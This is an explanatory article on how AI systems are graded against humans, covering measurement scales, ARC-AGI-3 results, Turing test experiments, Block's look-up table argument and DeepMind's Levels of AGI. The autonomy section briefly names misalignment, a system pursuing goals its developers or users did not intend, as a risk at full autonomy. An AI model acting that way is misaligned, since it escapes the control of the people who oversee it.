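# Grading AI systems by human-like capacities, and the problem of defining superintelligence

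## What it means to put AI systems on a scale

Researchers and companies often grade artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with people. Some schemes rank a system only by what it does, such as how many of a skilled adult's tasks it can complete. Others assess the mental abilities behind the work, such as memory and reasoning, and a few assess what a system wants or whether it is conscious. Two widely used terms depend on such comparisons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at about the human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system far above that level, though writers dispute the exact definition.

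GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, received very different grades within days. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model 99.9% under one set of conditions and 62.7% under another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation declined to call it AGI. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, level with OpenAI's previous model and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. Two researchers interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* hold opposing views that don't depend on these scores.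 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, doesn't call current systems AGI because they have to take in the entire internet and use vast amounts of computing power to answer even simple questions.

The graders disagreed mostly because they used different kinds of scale, different test conditions and different ideas of the human they were comparing Astra with. They disagreed very little about what Astra did.

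### Kinds of scale

The standard classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and the rules determine which statements the numerals support. The table lists the three of Stevens's scale types that matter here and adds the profile, which is a set of separate scores.

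| Kind of scale | Everyday example | Example from AI | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal (ordered categories) | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Named levels such as "competent" and "expert" | A is higher than B |
| Interval (equal steps) | Degrees Celsius | A capability score from a statistical model | A leads B by as much as C leads D |
| Ratio (equal steps and a true zero) | Length in centimetres | Number of moves needed to finish a game | A is twice B |
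| Profile (separate scores) | A school report with a mark for each subject | One score for each mental ability | A is higher than B in memory and lower in planning |

Stevens distinguished the types of scale by which changes to the numbers lose no information. Temperatures convert from Celsius to Fahrenheit without loss, but 30°C and 60°C become 86°F and 140°F, so the second figure is no longer double the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* attributes this to the Celsius scale's arbitrary zero, which does not mark an absence of temperature. The conversion does preserve ratios between differences, so the gap from 30°C to 60°C is twice the gap from 15°C to 30°C on either scale.

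Ordinal scales support even less. Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *On Measurement Scales* that nobody knows whether "strongly agree" in a survey lies as far from "agree" as "agree" does from "neutral". Which of two averages is higher can therefore depend on the numbers chosen for the grades. Suppose that a judge grades two AI systems from 1 to 4 on three tasks. System A gets 3, 3 and 3, and system B gets 2, 2 and 4, so A has the higher average, 3 against about 2.7. If the top grade is called 10 instead of 4, the order of the grades stays the same, but B's average rises to about 4.7 and overtakes A's. A has the higher median (the middle grade) both times, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales but, strictly speaking, not averages.

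Stevens tolerated breaches of this rule because averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the typology to guide statistical practice at all. However, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), public AI leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if the steps between them were equal, which can reverse the estimated effects. Collecting more data does not fix the error. The paper proposes a statistical model that separately estimates the system's ability, the task's difficulty and the judge's severity, without assuming that the grades are evenly spaced.

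Percentage scores can mislead as measures of ability. A count of solved tasks has a true zero, so a system that solves 60% of a test has solved twice as many tasks as one that solves 30%. But the first system is not necessarily twice as able, because the extra tasks may be only slightly harder than the rest, or enormously harder.

One way to get from percentages to equal steps is to model difficulty explicitly. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), place models and tests on one line with the formula

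$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of test $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that test respond to capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_b$ at 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, two to 88%, and three to 95%, so equal gains in capability add less and less to the score near the top. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no true zero and "twice as capable" is meaningless on it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a score of this type as its example of an interval scale for AI. The steps are equal only to the extent that the curve is accurate,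 and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not really capture what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity and found that the results agreed with expert opinion.

A profile avoids that assumption by giving a separate score for each ability. Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), rate every test question for how much it demands of each of a range of abilities. A system's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided that the question's other demands are lower. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, where the levels of demand run from 0 to 5. Profiles often yield no overall ranking, because one system is plainly ahead of another only if it is at least as good on every ability and better on some (called dominance). Otherwise,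 someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

### Capacity and performance

A capacity is something that a system is able to do or undergo. A performance is what it does on one occasion, and tests record only performances. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, shows how much the two can differ. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the puzzle games, so its developers examined the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of deleting them. The model then produced about a sixth as much output, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to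 38.3%, even though its ability had stayed the same.

Astra's two headline figures, both at maximum reasoning effort, come from different harnesses. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning. In the standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7%, and more effort did not always raise it. Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%).

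ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to handle. The other lets each model use the features its developer built for it. The higher score is better evidence of a model's capacity, since a low score may only mean that the test conditions hindered the model.

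High scores can also mislead. A system may have seen the answers in training. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore want the test questions kept private. Tools can also do the work that the test was meant to examine. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Evaluators who infer capability from scores must decide which of these variations are part of the capability and which are noise, and *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that they should state that decision openly. Capacity also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when nobody is testing its limits.

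A second distinction is between traits a system has and traits people attribute to it. A chess program's strength shows in the games it wins, regardless of who is watching. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if judges take it for a person in conversation, so the result depends partly on the judges, and a more expert jury might fail the same machine. AGI can also become a trait of the second kind. Goldstuck writes that when reporters pressed Brockman about Astra, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether the model qualified. Burnell and colleagues face a milder form of the problem. They grade the whole system, including its built-in tools, and concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

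### Behaviour, cognition and desire

Most of the schemes grade one of three capacities. Behavioural intelligence is competence judged only from what a system does. Cognition covers the broad mental abilities that psychologists call faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. A desire is a state that disposes a system to bring something about, though philosophers disagree about what else a desire requires.

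A system can have one of the three capacities without the others. A pocket calculator beats any person at long division, so on a narrow test of behaviour it is superhuman, but it cannot learn, direct attention or notice its own mistakes, and it wants nothing. A dog would fail the arithmetic test but clearly wants food. In practice, behaviour and cognition are less distinct than their labels suggest, because researchers mostly test cognition through behaviour too. Burnell and colleagues define their ten faculties by what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so.

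### The human baseline

"Human level" has no meaning until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and which conditions. The people tested under those conditions are the human baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether an AI system counts as human-level.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up. Astra, in the harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, whereas ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Both can be true if at least one person solved each game while the typical tester left some unfinished or took many more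 moves.

The unit of comparison matters as much as the comparison group. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has passed that mark on these games when efficiency is measured in moves, but not when it is measured in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the human testers cost roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts. ARC Prize adds that most of the human fee pays for a person's time. The electricity equivalent of the brain's energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, so the gap is even wider if only the brain's energy is counted.

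Other definitions compare AI systems with different groups of people. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This implies a comparison with people who do the work for a living, a much harder standard than the general public. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They would then report the percentage of this sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. These percentages are ordinal, so a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile need not represent the same improvement as a move from the 89th to the 99th. The scale also cannot measure further improvement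 once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race, and had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They would be able to acquire and reason with general knowledge, and would be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's baseline was thus the worker, the engineer and the staff officer. He added that such systems need not be conscious, nor have any other competence that their application does not require. (The version that Burnell and colleagues quote lacks the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition sound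 broader than it was.)

The term caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001 and say Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

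Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he had doubts about each word of the name; for example, no real system is totally general. The book's definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", so from early on the term covered both Gubrud's replacement for human labour and something closer to a mind. Its early users also did not treat the human level as a natural boundary, and Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point".

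Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter went on to collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Their own informal definition, which many researchers have since adopted, is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It leaves out consciousness and inner workings, and it sets no human baseline. It also makes generality part of intelligence, so a program that only plays chess counts for little, however well it plays. The informal definition does not settle how to compare two systems that succeed in different environments. That requires deciding how much each environment should count, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight.

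## Grading by behaviour

The oldest behavioural grade for machines is pass or fail. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed it to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He began with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when the man played. In what is now the standard version, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

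Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the contest while allowing questions on almost any subject. But a machine has to hide some of its strengths to pass. One of Turing's sample respondents pauses for about 30 seconds over 34,957 + 70,764 and then gives an answer that is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would have given a machine away. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well. Failing therefore proves little about whether a machine is intelligent, though passing is supposed to be evidence that it is.

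Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Programs were slow to become convincing. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges, never awarded its grand prize and ended in 2020.

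### Language models take the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen, and then had to decide which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

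Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with facts about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out key words and answers with stock phrases. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 more people from Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

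| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
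| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A model passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. This criterion is weak on its own, because interrogators who guessed at random would pass any system. But interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they could tell a person from a poor imitation. GPT-4.5 with the persona also met a stricter standard, since interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

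Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can appear more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what humans and AI systems are like, and a model can match those ideas better. Some interrogators even judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Few interrogators tested intellect as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the game tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

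A later model seems to have managed this too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked a language model to write its own instructions for passing as a human, then ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

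This is weaker evidence than the San Diego result. The experiment had no ELIZA to show that the judges could spot a bad imitation, and 36 verdicts are too few to rule out that judges are right about two times in three. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two. Language usually exposes people who imitate members of another social group, but here it misled the judges, who underestimated how well the model could write informally.

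Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a test's result depends on the judges' knowledge of AI, the prompt, and the community whose members the model imitates, as well as on the model itself. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model used climbing slang fluently but was unconvincing about fear and training.

### Block's look-up table

Better judges would not remove every difficulty. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could converse perfectly and still have no intelligence at all. He first took the judges out of the definition. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that one can specify which replies are sensible without relying on anybody's verdict. Intelligence in conversation would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party types. His argument against this definition runs as follows:

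1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible one-hour conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. A large and clever team could in principle record all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
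3. A simple machine stores the recordings. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
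5. But all it does is search a list. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking in advance.

Block concludes that the definition is wrong, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In his view the process need not be human, so Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent, and so could a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems. He objects to the table because it only repeats what other people thought of. He compares it to a man who seems brilliant because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other.

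An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block's own rough estimate is $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limits the interrogator to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and still gets about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. Fifty exchanges would need a table with more than $10^{17{,}000}$ entries. The observable universe has a volume of only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, each far smaller than any particle.

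Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Copeland and Proudfoot, quoted by McDermott, respond that Turing never proposed a definition. He needed to claim only that a machine that does well in the game in the actual world thinks, so a table too large to exist is not a counterexample. This defends the game as a practical test but doesn't answer Block's point about the concept of intelligence. Another possible reply is to amend the definition so that a system must reply sensibly without an explosive amount of searching. Block points out that this adds a condition on the system's inner workings, which is what he was arguing for.

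McDermott challenges the claim that the table is stupid. If scientists wrote an intelligent program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could work out its answers for every possible conversation and store them, as programmers often do to speed up software. The result would be Block's table, but its answers could not be credited to a team of writers. McDermott holds that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should attribute them to the stored version too. This follows only if the conversion preserves intelligence, which Block's argument gives reason to doubt. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner process. On that view, a behaviourist can agree with Block that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster.

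No AI system could contain Block's table, but a language model can contain a tiny part of such a table if its training data included a test's questions and answers. Jones and Bergen mention this worry about fixed tests, and see it as an advantage of the Turing test that interrogators can make up questions and follow up on weaknesses as they go.

For many purposes, the result matters much more than the inner process. A company that wants its accounts done correctly can check the accounts without deciding whether the software thinks. Morris and colleagues take this view in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They separate the question of whether a machine thinks from the question of what it can do, and they consider its abilities easier to measure and more important for judging the effects of AI.

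### The Levels of AGI

The Google DeepMind researchers wrote the first version of their scheme in 2023 and revised it in 2025. They reject the Turing test as a measure of AGI, partly because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. After comparing nine existing definitions and related ideas, they propose six principles for a better one:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** A system need not think as humans do, or be conscious, to count as AGI.
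2. **Generality and performance.** A system has to handle many kinds of task and do them well. Attempting everything unreliably is not enough.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** A robot body is optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the work, even if laws or public opposition keep it out of use.
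5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically.
6. **A path, not an endpoint.** Progress should have several levels, as driving automation does, so that each can have its own tests and list of risks.

The resulting grid has performance on one axis and generality on the other. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are the paper's approximate placements, most of them from 2023.

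| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as they were in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None yet |
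| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish | None yet; the authors call this artificial superintelligence |

AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, but it does this better than the world's top scientists, which places it at Level 5 in the narrow column. The ChatGPT of 2023 could do far more kinds of work. It was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues placed it at Level 1 in the general column. AlphaFold has the higher level, but neither system is better at everything,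 since AlphaFold cannot write an essay.

People can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they have different levels of the grid in mind. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI fits the Emerging level. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits Competent, and OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work is closer to Exceptional.

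### Difficulties in applying the levels

Level 0 does not follow the first principle. By performance alone, a calculator would be at Level 5 for arithmetic. It is at Level 0 because it isn't counted as AI, which is a judgement about the kind of machine it is. Mechanical Turk can handle a wide range of tasks, but it is also at Level 0 because people do the work. This is sensible and close to Block's point that a performance can mislead when the intelligence behind it belongs to someone else. So even a scheme meant to ignore processes requires looking at them to decide which systems to grade.

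A system's percentile depends on which adults count as skilled. Morris and colleagues use a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. But fluent writers include both professional novelists and people who write little more than text messages, and a system's grade can depend on which group it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people in a city can translate from Finnish into English, and 100 of them do it for a living. A system that beats 600 of the thousand, including ten of the professionals, is Competent compared with everyone who has the skill. Compared with the professionals alone, it is only at the 10th percentile, well below Competent.

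"Levels of AGI" does not always compare systems with the group its grades specify. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system produces better pictures than most people could draw. But Expert is supposed to mean the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and most people are not skilled illustrators. The paper adds that the system may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. DALL-E 2's grade thus depends on whether one follows the fourth principle, which looks at potential, or tests the system with ordinary users, as the fifth would suggest.

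A system's grade also depends on the tools available to the humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues would prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The same car could earn a higher grade against a driver without them.

The paper also leaves open how many tasks a system must do well to count as general. It requires a given level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks, later accepts a pass on the majority of a future benchmark as enough for practical purposes, and then suggests that the necessary share will probably be very high but short of 100%. The omission of an exact figure is deliberate, but the choice of figure can change a system's grade by two levels. This would happen, for example, to a system that reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 55 tasks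 out of 100 and the 60th percentile on another 30, and does no better than an unskilled person on the last 15.

| Share of tasks required | Resulting general level |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Expert |
| At least 80% | Competent |
| At least 90% | Emerging |

The list of tasks matters as much as the cut-off. If the 55 strong results are all in programming, someone could merge them into a few broader tasks, and the system would no longer be at the Expert level on most of the list. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, but they do not propose a list. They say systems cannot be placed unambiguously until a standard benchmark exists. Ruling out a level is easier, since it takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Google DeepMind's later framework of ten faculties groups tasks by the mental ability they require.

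A single level also hides how uneven a system's abilities can be, with some far above the human baseline and others below it. The grid lists the 2023 language models twice, as Competent narrow systems for essays and simple code and as Emerging general systems overall. The overall level gives little indication of which abilities are ahead, and that can matter for safety. "Levels of AGI" gives the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. It recommends that developers publish all of a model's levels with each release. For decisions about a particular use, that list would be more useful than the overall grade, and it avoids the dispute over how to combine the scores.

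### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, because an AI system that can do a job is not necessarily left to do it alone. The scale describes how people and the system divide the work. The last column gives the AI levels at which they think each arrangement is likely to work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI needed |
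| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and AI automates minor parts | Reading a sign with a translation app | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training at chess with a program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
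| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence |

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones for the same arrangement, because a general system's abilities are uneven, so an Emerging AGI may already be Competent or even Expert at the task.

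Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. An examiner might still want a learner to take a driving test in a car without automation, even when fully self-driving cars are common. The risks also vary with the AI's role. People who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, and people who use it as a consultant may trust it too much. When AI acts as an expert, the authors expect mass job losses to become a concern. At Level 5, they list concentration of power and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

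Morris and colleagues also take Level 5, the top level, to imply that the system can act as people intend without constant supervision and consult them when it should. A system that worked entirely alone towards the wrong goal would not strictly meet this definition, even though Morris and colleagues list misalignment among the level's risks.

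## Grading by cognitive faculties

The Levels of AGI need a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not write. Such a list could be endless, so two later schemes start from the mental abilities that people use across many tasks. Holding a few numbers in mind, for example, helps with arithmetic, cooking and following directions. A grade for each ability could therefore help predict how a system will do on untested tasks, if the abilities carry over between tasks in machines as they do in people.

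### How psychologists divide up cognition

Psychologists identify mental abilities by finding which test scores rise and fall together. They give a large group of people many short tests, such as defining words, answering factual questions and matching rotated shapes, and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. People who define words well also tend to answer factual questions well, and this link is stronger than the one between defining words and matching shapes. Psychologists then use a statistical method called factor analysis to explain each cluster of correlated tests by an underlying ability, or factor.

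The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model draws together more than a century of such studies. Its name comes from the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by another psychologist, Kevin McGrew, which has three layers:

- **General intelligence.** A single factor, known as *g*, reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.
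- **Broad abilities.** McGrew lists 16, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and smell.
- **Narrow abilities.** There are more than 80, such as memory span, which is how many items a person can repeat back in order.

Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time follow the CHC model, explicitly or implicitly, which makes it an obvious source of tests for AI systems. But the model comes from factor analysis, which works on differences between people. If everyone in a group got the same score on a test, that score could not correlate with anything, and the analysis would miss the ability behind it. The correlations were also found in people and may not hold for AI systems. A person who reasons well usually has a decent memory too, but an AI system might reason well and remember nothing from one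 day to the next.

### The ten domains of "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including McGrew, turn the CHC model into a marking scheme. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They leave out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and divide the rest into ten domains worth 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI. They give fluid reasoning no extra weight because they doubt that it predicts an AI's performance on other cognitive tests as strongly as it does a person's.

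The table gives a sample test from each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Sample test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
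| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and notice when it changes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
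| Auditory processing | Say whether two spoken nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The three memory domains accounted for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked.

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities, most of them with a pass mark. The test for induction (discovering a rule from examples) is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a pattern. A system earns no points below the human median, one point from the median up, and two from the 90th percentile. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures, for up to four points. In economics or geography, a system passes with the top grade in an American high-school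 Advanced Placement exam, as long as it has not simply memorized the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let graders choose the best tests available at the time. This makes the scheme harder for developers to game than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

The pass marks are also stricter than the definition suggests. The induction test is set so that about nine people in ten would miss full marks. Another test asks for a limerick to be reproduced after two days, which many graduates could not do. A system could therefore match most well-educated adults and still score below 100%. The authors acknowledge that a full score represents someone who has mastered all the tested dimensions, rather than anyone with a college degree.

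They also warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The total also depends on how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalizes uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 only about 24%. The choice of domains isn't settled either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from the same CHC model and gives half the marks to sensing and movement.

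In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on other tests suggest that newer models would do better in some domains. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April 2026 that the best models scored below 1% on those games. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even in the standard harness. It would probably earn the mark for adaptation, but the mark is worth only one point.

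Further progress in mathematics cannot raise the total on the Hendrycks scale, because GPT-5 already earned all 10 points for it. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems far beyond most well-educated adults. Astra would still get the same 10 points. A high total therefore depends mostly on memory, vision and speed.

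When Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition in October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. One of them, Adam Khoja, made a longer-term forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay he wrote with Hiscott. He gave a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

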